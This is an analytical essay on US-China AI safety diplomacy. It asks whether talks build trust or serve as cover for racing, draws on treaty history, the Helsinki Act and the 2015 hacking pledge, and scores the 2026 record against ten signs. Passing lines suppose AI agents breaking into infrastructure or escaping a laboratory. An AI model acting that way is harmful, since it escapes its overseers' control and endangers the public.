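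*“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* ("The 'Carolina Principles' Hide a Selfish American Calculation," 2026), a Global Times commentary by a Fudan University scholar, makes the Chinese version of the charge. It argues that light rules lower costs for American companies at home and open foreign markets to a package of American chips, cloud services and models. Because Washington advocates low barriers while withholding chips from China, the scholar believes its real policy is to spread technology to partners and restrict competitors. The commentary adds that developing countries may get cheap access at first and end up dependent.

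The commercial part of the charge is well supported. The Straits Times' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G-20 tech meeting* reported that American goals at the meeting largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of which are American. But the commentary leaves out that China had endorsed the same principles nine days earlier. Wong and Fedasiuk also accuse China of exporting its rules together with its equipment, which is much the same charge. Both accusations can be true, but neither is evidence that either country would have built AI more slowly without its diplomacy.

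Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and his stated aim is still American "dominance".

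Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to a count in Tom's Hardware. They set these plans months before the accord, so the accord cannot explain them. Thorbecke (2026) suggests in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that competition among the American companies may explain more of the spending than rivalry with China does.

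The US government has done more about safety through measures that earned it less credit. According to the Center for American Progress, the government created a secret system in 2026 that in practice licenses the most advanced American models. Export controls took two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These measures are better evidence of real concern than the accord, because a government that only wanted to look responsible would have publicised its rules. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the rules are strict or who gets exemptions.

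### South Korea's summit

South Korea is a middle power with large chipmakers and ambitions to become one of the top three countries in AI. In May 2024, it hosted an international AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies, including Samsung and China's Zhipu, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This was a conditional promise of restraint, but each company chose its own threshold.

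Seven months later, the South Korean parliament passed a binding AI law, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers of the largest models to manage the risks of those models, but also promotes the industry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government postponed fines for at least a year. Hosting the summit may have made it embarrassing to pass no law. But legislators had been working on AI bills for years, so the summit may only have sped up their work.

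### What happened after countries signed human-rights treaties

AI declarations are too recent for anyone to measure their long-term effects, but scholars have measured those of human-rights treaties. A government that signs a treaty against torture gets credit immediately, though most of the people giving it credit cannot see inside its prisons. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, compared the records of 166 countries over nearly 40 years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and women's political representation.

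Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better human rights records than those that had not. But once Hathaway controlled for factors such as wealth and war, ratification was often associated with a worse record than expected. Full democracies did better. Her explanation is essentially the cover claim applied to human rights. She argued that ratifying lets a government declare support for a norm, which may relieve the pressure to follow it because nobody monitors the treaties closely.

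Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), using reports of political killings, torture and imprisonment from 1976 to 1999. Governments that had committed to more treaties did not become less repressive, and sometimes became more so. But repression was lower in countries whose citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations. They called this a paradox of empty promises, because insincere governments had helped to make human rights a standard that activists could use against them.

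These comparisons can be seriously misleading because a government may ratify in response to criticism of its abuses, and its record would then look bad even if the treaty had helped. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons tried to separate the treaty's effect from the reasons for joining. She used factors such as a country's legal tradition and how many of its neighbours had ratified, which affect the decision to join but, she argued, do not directly affect how the government treats people.

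Simmons found that treaties improved the protection of several rights, most clearly in countries between dictatorship and stable democracy. People there had reason to demand their rights and some chance of success through lawsuits or protests. Citizens of stable democracies usually had less need of a treaty, and citizens of harsh dictatorships could rarely use one.

Christopher Fariss also found, in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), that monitors had become stricter over the decades, so a country with unchanged prisons could receive a worse score. When he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture had better records, contradicting the earlier findings. The evidence that empty promises make governments behave worse is therefore weak. There is better evidence that a promise does little by itself where nobody in the country can use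 it.

### How Helsinki's promises came back

The Soviet Union signed the 1975 Helsinki Final Act mainly to get Western acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. Besides setting rules on military manoeuvres, the Act committed governments to respect freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and to make it easier for families to reunite across borders. These commitments worried several members of the Politburo. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko assured them, "We are masters in our own house," according to the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin.

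Their decision was reasonable if they cared mostly about the near future. Suppose a promise brings a reward R now and has a probability q of causing a cost C after T years. If a leader values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, signing pays when

R > q × δᵀ × C.

Suppose R is 1, C is 10, q is 0.3 and T is 10 years. A leader with a δ of 0.9 expects a cost of about 1.05, which is more than R, and refuses to sign. A leader with a δ of 0.8 expects a cost of only 0.32, which is less than R, and signs. Vague promises therefore attract impatient leaders even when the eventual cost might be high, and a successor may have to bear it.

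Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected complaints of abuse and sent reports to the governments that had signed. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Act in Charter 77, a public demand that their government keep its commitments. The US Congress created a commission to monitor compliance, and Western diplomats could name prisoners at the signatories' regular review meetings.

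At first it was mostly the activists who suffered. Police arrested Orlov in 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. In 1982 the three members of the Moscow group who were still free shut it down.

The Soviet Union's human-rights promises in the Helsinki Final Act had more effect once Gorbachev wanted a better reputation. In 1986 his government proposed holding a human-rights conference in Moscow, and Western governments used their consent as a bargaining tool. By the time they agreed in January 1989, Moscow had freed many political prisoners, allowed more people to emigrate and stopped jamming Western radio stations. Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Act helped bring about the end of communist rule. Gorbachev's reforms were probably more important, but activists and diplomats had kept a detailed list of steps he could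 take to show that the reforms were real.

### Who could hold governments to their words on AI

The United States has many people who could play this role. The Center for American Progress reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 asking the government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier". State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and campaigners have sued to make the secret licensing rules public. From 2028, an Illinois law will require outside audits of the most advanced models.

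These people need a promise specific enough that they can tell whether a company has broken it. The White House accord contains a few, such as hiring an auditor, which an employee would know about. Although the accord is voluntary, a company that falsely advertised its compliance could be sued under consumer-protection law. The Carolina Principles would mostly help the other side, since lobbyists could quote them to argue against a new regulator.

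The Chinese Communist Party would not let anyone found an independent group to record its broken promises, but its scientific advisers have more freedom to speak. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who advises the government and helps lead the AI Safety and Development Association, publicly endorsed the questions Xi raised in Shanghai, according to Fudan University (2026). He or Yi Zeng could quote Xi's words on human control to argue for testing an open model before its release, and officials would find it awkward to call that disloyal, though neither man could safely publish a report saying that Xi had broken his word.

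Foreign governments could quote Xi more freely. WAICO's other 28 founding members have signed a text themselves, as the Helsinki governments did. But many of them want Chinese models and training, and a regular review would achieve little if the only standard were that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair". They would have a more specific standard to apply if WAICO required developers to publish their safety tests before releasing an open model.

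## Talks used as leverage: linkage, suspension and broken pledges

If a government values safety talks, whether for their results or for the reputation they bring, its rival can gain leverage by withholding them. The rival can demand a concession before it attends, walk out to punish an unrelated act, or offer cooperation on safety in return for something else. Diplomats call it *linkage* when cooperation on one subject depends on concessions in another. In 1969, for example, President Nixon delayed arms talks with Moscow, hoping to get Soviet help over Vietnam.

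A walkout also costs the government that stages it, because it loses whatever it was getting from the talks. Let *w* be that loss, *X* the value of the concession it wants and *q* the chance that walking out will win it. Walking out pays when

*qX* > *w*.

Suppose a year of AI talks is worth a tenth as much to Beijing as looser chip controls. Suspending the talks for a year then makes sense if it has more than a one in ten chance of loosening the controls. If the talks were worth half as much as looser controls, the chance would have to be above one half. Talks that achieve little are therefore the easiest to suspend. A government that relies on a rival's warnings has more reason to stay in the talks, but it will also concede more to keep the rival from leaving.

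### The American charge

McGuire bases much of his claim that Beijing uses safety talks to get American technology on the Geneva meeting of 2024, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. Beijing certainly had a motive, since Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI. But the diplomats may have wanted chips as the price of cooperating, or they may just have thought the controls were the more urgent problem. Washington did little afterwards to draw out China's technical experts. A few months later it organised a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

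Two months before the Geneva talks, Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, wrote in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) that they expected Beijing to trade "purported cooperation on AI safety" for access to American technology and data. They also expected it to sign agreements that held American companies back, break those agreements, and then demand more concessions in return for complying.

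Their best example is Westinghouse, an American company whose reactor design China adopted under a 2006 agreement. Over the next decade, groups tied to the Chinese government stole Westinghouse's technical data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. The case shows that a partner may steal from a company while working with it. But the agreement was to supply technology, whereas a safety exchange can leave most of the technology out.

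Their other examples are less convincing. De la Bruyère and Picarsic criticise China for building coal plants despite its climate pledges, but its main pledge at the time allowed emissions to keep rising until about 2030. They also write that COVID-19 probably came from a Chinese laboratory that received American money, but nobody has established that it did.

The predicted trade has not happened so far. Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, four months before the two presidents revived the AI dialogue. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Reuters report, published during the May summit, that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each. Nvidia had delivered none of them when the Fudan article appeared later that month, though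 the timing looks suspicious. Beijing may have been using the talks to get chips, but it disliked the conditions on these, which included paying Washington a share of the revenue and sending the chips through the United States for testing.

There is better evidence that good relations in general delayed American controls. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent pushed for action on chips for months, but Trump's courtship of Xi and advisers who opposed commercial warfare slowed him down. During those months, China could still get American computing power through loopholes. This is the kind of gain McGuire fears, but AI safety was only a small part of the relationship that produced it.

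### Would a wider lead make China accept limits?

McGuire proposes limiting the dialogue to safety while putting "maximum pressure" on China's chip supply. He estimates that China is about eight months behind and will produce only 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. He thinks the lead could grow to 18 or 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes. In his view, Beijing would then give up hope of catching up, fear American models more, and accept an agreement in return for even modest limits on those models.

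Let *R* be the value to China of a limit on both sides, *W* the value of catching up and winning, and *c* the chance that it can. If losing is worth nothing, China prefers the limit when

*R* > *cW*.

With *W* = 10 and *c* = 0.5, racing is worth 5, so Beijing will turn down a limit worth 4. If tighter controls cut *c* to 0.3, racing is worth 3 and Beijing would prefer the limit. But a limit agreed when China is two years behind could keep it there. If that reduces the limit's value to 2, Beijing will go on racing. To change Beijing's choice, the controls have to reduce the value of racing by more than they reduce the value of the limit.

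McGuire would answer that the deal also restrains the United States, which raises *R*. But a country two years ahead has less reason to offer such a deal. His diagnosis also weakens the case for his remedy. If fear of falling behind drives Chinese policy, as he thinks, more pressure would increase that fear until Beijing gave up.

Some historical evidence supports each side. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bombs. The two countries agreed to limit offensive missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Kimmel thinks China is following a similar path by racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while behind. But the Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defences when it feared falling behind, though the United States had to give up the chance to exploit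 its advantage.

A wider lead might still make AI safer, even if it doesn't change Beijing's mind. According to the news site Domino Theory, Anthropic argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time on safety. This argument depends on American companies using a longer lead to slow down, which Trump has not asked them to do with the lead they already have.

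### The Chinese charge

Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers think Washington asks for guardrails when the American lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. If they are right, McGuire's plan would end American interest in an agreement just when China became willing to sign one.

Bessent takes the opposite view. He told CNBC in May that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States was. But when Washington revived the talks, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on one benchmark, according to Fudan University, citing Stanford's AI Index. The timing fits the Chinese theory at least as well as Bessent's.

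This suspicion predates AI. McGuire himself notes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. A weaker state has good reason to ask whether a limit proposed by a stronger one would make its weakness permanent.

Joint testing also worries Chinese experts because inspectors who could examine a model's code and training data might collect intelligence on Chinese companies. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials recommended the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible argument to make in Washington, but it gives Chinese security officials good reason to oppose the talks.

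On 30 August 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, set two conditions for "substantive" talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The United States had to prove that its own companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, and the participants had to agree on where genuine security threats ended and "mere technological competition" began. A longer Spanish version of the report, Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*, adds the post's claim that Washington wanted to turn its own safety limits into default rules for the world.

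Beijing's officials joined the first session three weeks later without insisting on these conditions. Washington had offered no public proof about its companies, and the two sides had announced no agreed definition of a threat. The post may have been a bargaining position, or a message to readers at home. The word "substantive" also allowed Beijing to attend and decide later whether the talks had been substantive.

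An essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave those making the charge something new to cite on 12 September. It called for both slower AI development worldwide and continued restrictions on selling chips to China. The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). State-owned China Daily called the proposed slowdown "self-serving".

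Chinese editors were right that Amodei wanted to preserve the American lead. But he was also asking his own company and its American competitors to slow down, which would be a large sacrifice for a pretext. He also wasn't speaking for Washington. Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "SICK conspiracy" that could help China. His administration openly says it wants to win, so it has little need to disguise chip controls as safety policy.

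Despite Chinese hostility to the American proposal, some in China took the danger seriously. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports that on the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body warned that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", the same danger Amodei had raised. The editorial also supported the planned dialogue.

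### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a commercial advantage. Linkage helped produce this promise. In May 2014, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking Westinghouse and other companies. In the weeks before Xi's visit, news leaked that Washington was preparing sanctions. A senior Chinese security official flew to Washington to negotiate, and after the pledge Obama held the sanctions back.

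The pledge did not ban spying for national security, so it did not cover the theft of millions of American government personnel records. Even when hackers stole commercial secrets, whether they had broken the pledge depended on what they intended to do with them. Kimmel calls the agreement unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. A promise not to use AI safety exchanges to build better models would have the same weakness.

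At first the pledge seemed to work. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye reported that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen steeply. Press reports put the drop at about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The criminal charges and public exposure of Chinese hackers may have started it. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which would have made it harder for officers to sell stolen secrets on the side.

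Part of the apparent fall may also have come from hackers becoming better at hiding, since FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. Another American company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to break into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the pledge. The threat of sanctions probably reduced intrusions, because FireEye saw a sharp drop in the months before the summit, but it is much harder to tell whether the pledge reduced them further.

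By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its word. The US Trade Representative concluded that the hacking had continued, and a senior official at the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. That December, prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. The Trade Representative had an interest in the finding, which helped justify tariffs, but the criminal charges described in some detail a campaign that had continued past 2015.

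The pledge is fairly good evidence for the American charge, because China avoided sanctions by making a promise that nobody could enforce. It is also evidence that pressure tied to a particular act can change behaviour for a time. The two countries were still arguing about the subject in October 2026, when China's commerce ministry protested against new American sanctions over "theft of trade secrets", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

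### Channels that stopped working

In 1998, the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their officers discuss safety at sea. Like the American-Soviet naval agreement of 1972, it provided for regular meetings, but unlike it, it contained no rules for how captains should behave. In 2014, the two militaries added voluntary rules for encounters.

Despite the agreement, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island in April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. Washington then cut back military contacts. In December 2020, Chinese officers did not attend a scheduled maritime meeting because of a dispute over its agenda.

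After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings and other military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and crime. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the two countries' crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, Kimmel writes. Washington also withheld contact as a punishment when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing because of the balloon.

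| Channel | Dispute | What happened | When contact resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime safety meetings | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Beijing cancelled them in August 2022 | April 2024 |
| Climate talks | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Beijing suspended them in August 2022 | November 2022, when the presidents met |
| Calls between defence ministers | Chinese balloon | Beijing did not take the call in February 2023 | April 2024 |
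| Nuclear arms control talks | American arms sales to Taiwan | Beijing suspended them in July 2024 | Not before Biden left office |

None of these disputes was about the subject of the talks it interrupted. Beijing apparently chose to suspend talks that Washington valued and that Beijing could do without for a while. Ships and aircraft kept encountering each other during the 20 months without maritime talks, so the risk those talks were meant to reduce remained. A gap that long could matter more for AI. If models double in capability every four months, as McGuire says, they would double five times before officials met again.

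The suspensions did not stop all progress. Four months after Beijing suspended the nuclear arms control talks, Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Leaders can reach an understanding while their officials are not talking, but they cannot personally handle every AI incident. An unanswered call on an emergency line does more harm than a cancelled meeting, because the caller may take silence for hostility.

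### Keeping chips out of the talks

Several American writers, including McGuire and Sheehan, want to protect safety talks by keeping export controls out of them. Kimmel would leave the controls to economic channels, where officials already discuss them. Thorbecke argues that existential risks must not become bargaining chips.

American officials also say the controls are not up for negotiation, but Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "will certainly bring them up". Zhang Ao and two other researchers at Fudan University call chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. In their view, a safety meeting that ignored chips would leave out the best evidence of Washington's intentions.

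The separation also favours the country that imposes the controls, because Washington can discuss the dangers it cares about most without conceding anything over its restrictions, while Beijing has to set aside its main complaint. According to Domino Theory, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, warns that publicly describing Chinese progress as dependent on theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder.

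Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening chip export controls in return for a safety pact. This would give Beijing a reason to accept a limit, but if China broke its promise, the United States could not take back the chips it had sold. Washington could sell them in small batches as inspectors confirmed compliance, though the two countries would first have to agree on inspection.

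Separating the talks from chips has two parts, and either can hold without the other. The first is keeping chips off the agenda, which Beijing has never accepted. The second is continuing to meet whatever happens over chips, which the governments have done since September. In October, Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry condemned the order and, in the same statement, urged the United States to "make good use" of the AI dialogue. The ministry used the dialogue as an argument against the restrictions but did not threaten to leave it.

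The November rule on rented chips was a harder test. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. China's commerce ministry called the rule a departure from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Xi still met Trump two days later, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

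On 24 November, China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States. "We're having some patience," said Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, who added that China could still act later. The extension is weak evidence of how much Beijing values the AI dialogue, because Beijing had a trade truce to protect and Xi faces a major party congress in 2027. Nvidia had also brought Huang back as chief executive after Trump lobbied for his return, so Beijing had regained its most prominent American ally against the controls.

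The patience may not last. On 30 November, Beijing imposed export controls on some advanced robots, and Washington published a warning about doing business in China. The next day, the commerce ministry said the American limits on rented computing power were aimed at suppressing Chinese AI, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The trade truce expires in January. If it collapses, Bessent and He will have to argue over tariffs while they compare safety tests. The incident channel would be easier to keep open if technical staff with no role in trade ran it.

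The United States and China could not keep chips out of their talks forever, because a dialogue that moved from accidents to a limit on computing power would have to cover how many chips each country has and where they are. Chinese officials already worry that chips could be fitted with backdoors while passing through the United States for testing, and they would probably be more suspicious of American chips designed to report their own location.

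## Signs that separate trust-building from cover

Two days after China denounced the November chip rule, Xi met Trump and promised more cooperation on AI. A government might make that promise because it values the safety work, or because it wants to look responsible while it builds AI faster. Telling these motives apart requires evidence that would look different under each.

A useful sign is much more likely to appear if cooperation is leading to restraint than if it is cover for racing. It is also visible to people outside the two governments and hard for officials to fake. Attendance at talks is a poor sign because a government that is racing also has reasons to attend.

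Warm communiqués don't distinguish trust-building from cover either, because Chinese officials describe many different meetings in the same words. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on trade in New York on 20 September. The commerce ministry used the same phrase for talks on farm products in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

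Leaders' remarks are hardly better signs. On 24 September Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Eight weeks later he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" (KJZZ, 2026, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*). He gave no details. He also told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The change in tone may be real, but it has not yet limited what any laboratory can build.

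### Compliance and depth

A record of kept promises looks like stronger evidence. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaty commitments. They thought states usually fail because the terms are unclear or they lack the means to comply, so help and discussion matter more than punishment.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states choose which agreements to sign and prefer ones that require little of them. The important measure is the *depth of cooperation*, or how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. Near-perfect compliance without enforcement may only show that an agreement is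 shallow.

Suppose a government plans ten very large training runs next year. If it signs an agreement allowing twelve, it can comply without changing its plans. If it signs one allowing five and secretly carries out six, it has cheated but still done four fewer than it planned. An observer who counted only violations would prefer the first agreement.

Both governments have probably kept to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But if neither ever meant to let AI decide on a launch, the statement required almost no change in their behavior. A promise to set up an incident channel is similarly easy to keep when nobody has said what must go through it.

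A shallow first agreement is not evidence of cover. The Montreal Protocol's first cuts were inadequate, but governments deepened them within three years. Cover becomes a concern when an agreement stays shallow after its parties have had time and good reason to deepen it. To judge an agreement's depth, observers have to compare what a state builds with what it had planned to build before the talks.

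### Ten signs

| Sign | If cooperation builds trust | If it provides cover | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in the room | People who test models attend, and the same people return | Senior officials attend alone, or testers come once | Delegation lists |
| A fixed next session | Both sides set a date before they part, and keep it | Each meeting depends on the next summit | Joint texts, ministry briefings |
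| Survival of a political crisis | Working meetings continue during a dispute over Taiwan or trade | One side suspends them and loses little | Records of meetings held and cancelled |
| Real use of the incident channel | Each side reports failures in its own laboratories before the press does | Only test messages, or complaints about the other side | Yearly counts of messages, dates of known incidents |
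| Matching domestic rules | New duties for companies or armed forces follow the talks | Nothing changes at home | Laws, regulations, military directives |
| Narrower terms | Later texts define words such as "incident" | The same vague words return | Successive texts, side by side |
| Outside checks | Each side lets foreign or neutral experts confirm something | Everything depends on each side's word | Inspection terms, visits |
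| Growth of the agenda | Topics move from warnings towards limits | Topics multiply but none restricts anyone | Agendas, official accounts |
| New building programmes | Building stays at or below earlier plans | Programmes beyond earlier plans follow an agreement within weeks | Budgets, plans from before the talks |
| Talks cited against limits | Officials mention the talks when proposing rules | Officials mention them when refusing rules or questions | Speeches, hearings |

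A government's willingness to report bad news about its own laboratories is among the strongest signs of trust-building, because a government that joined talks to protect its reputation would damage it by reporting such news. Honest reports would also be most useful when they were most embarrassing. According to the researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Admitting that an agent had escaped from a named laboratory would help provide that assurance.

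Two governments could use an incident channel often without ever accepting limits on AI. That would support Sheehan's case for making AI safer in parallel, but not the claim that cooperation is a stepping stone to restraint. Outside checks, domestic rules and talks that have progressed to discussing limits are stronger signs of restraint.

Counting the signs can mislead because several may have the same cause. If five signs are each twice as likely under trust-building as under cover, and they appear independently, together they favour trust-building by 32 to 1. If one enthusiastic minister brought about all five, they favour it by only about 2 to 1, and they may not last after the minister leaves office.

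### Three older agreements

In the autumn of 1963, the test ban showed signs of both trust-building and cover. Scientists from both sides had worked together on detection since 1958, the terms were precise, and each side could check compliance with its own instruments. But the treaty set up no standing commission, and Kennedy had publicly promised the Senate an aggressive programme of underground tests. An observer could have correctly concluded that the treaty would stop one kind of testing while the race continued underground, but could not have known that a full ban would take another 33 years to negotiate.

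The Helsinki measures looked unpromising for a decade. Their terms were weak and Washington accused Moscow of breaking them, though diplomats kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan. The stronger signs of trust-building came in September 1986, when the Stockholm Document introduced stricter terms and compulsory inspections. Observers could see those changes immediately, four years before the treaty that limited tanks and aircraft. Working out how much of the change was due to Gorbachev took hindsight and some argument.

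The Vienna talks on cutting forces in central Europe continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but ended in 1989 without a treaty. Stricter terms were therefore a better sign of trust-building than a long series of meetings.

When the Biological Weapons Convention was signed in 1972, everyone could see that it had no inspectors. The United States, which had given up its biological weapons, signed the same text as the Soviet Union, which was secretly expanding its programme. The lack of inspection showed that cheating would be easy but not who would cheat. Each country's conduct at home was more informative. The United States destroyed its stocks and showed a Soviet minister around former weapons buildings, while the Soviet Union offered no comparable evidence. But the most important sign, the new Soviet building programme, stayed hidden until a defector described it in 1989.

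Soviet diplomats gave another warning sign when they complained that questions about the Sverdlovsk outbreak were harming the convention. American officials could recognise this as evasion at once, long before scientists traced the anthrax to its source.

These cases are a weak test of the table. Signs are easy to fit to events whose outcomes are known, and three cases cannot show how often the signs would mislead. In a fairer test, people who did not know the outcomes would score a larger set of agreements, using documents available when governments signed them.

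### The US–China record to December 2026

For the current talks, "absent" means the public record lacks evidence that would normally appear there, such as a published law. "Unknown" means the sign could easily have occurred without becoming public.

It is unclear who discussed AI in September. Xinhua's article named He Lifeng, Bessent and US Trade Representative Greer, and mentioned AI in only one sentence. Neither that article nor Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) mentioned a technical expert, but experts often attend such meetings without appearing in the news.

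A new working group on agriculture met in Beijing within a week of the Shenzhen summit, and China's commerce ministry announced this the day after the meeting ended. There has been no such announcement about November's AI session, and the ministry would probably have made one if a formal session had taken place. But farm trade is easier, as the consultant George Chen told Ng, and governments may want to start with something that produces quick results. A delay on AI could therefore reflect the difficulty of the subject as much as indifference.

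The first official dialogue did not survive a change of president. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged Trump's incoming team to continue it but found little interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The new dialogue has faced a smaller shock. On 17 November, China's foreign ministry called the American chip controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. The presidents met anyway, but a summit attracts more attention than a working session and is harder to cancel, so their meeting is weak evidence of whether the working talks would survive.

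The terms have not become more specific. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a human could satisfy the Shenzhen understanding by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. It adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limit on military systems. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did agree in November on a written statement criticising the International Criminal Court and calling for United Nations reform, according to The Insider's *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20* (2026). A text on AI would have been harder to negotiate, but the leaders were willing to put some things in writing that month.

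Trump announced the joint guardrails at the same briefing where he promised to keep pushing for American data centres. Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command came five days after Xi's state visit ended. Both fit the pattern of a new buildup announced alongside an agreement only loosely, because Trump supported data centres long before the talks and a new military command takes more than five days to plan.

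No official is known to have cited the talks as a reason to refuse limits on AI. The closest American example is Trump's September post, which used China's supposed agreement to defend leaving AI alone. The closest Chinese example is the commerce ministry's October protest, which mentioned the dialogue but objected to American restrictions rather than defending China's own laboratories.

| Sign | Mark | Basis | Source |
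|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in the room | Unknown | Only senior officials named in September | Xinhua |
| A fixed next session | Unknown | Promised for November, no confirmation since | *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* |
| Survival of a political crisis | Unknown | Presidents met after the chip rule; no working session confirmed | AsiaOne |
| Real use of the incident channel | Unknown | Still an idea shortly before Shenzhen; no message reported since | The Straits Times |
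| Matching domestic rules | Absent | Two US bills to keep humans responsible for military AI have not passed | Frudd |
| Narrower terms | Absent | No definition of "major" military actions | TechRadar |
| Outside checks | Absent | No method of monitoring explained | TechRadar |
| Growth of the agenda | Present | Testing methods and military decisions added, though only orally | The Straits Times and VOA |
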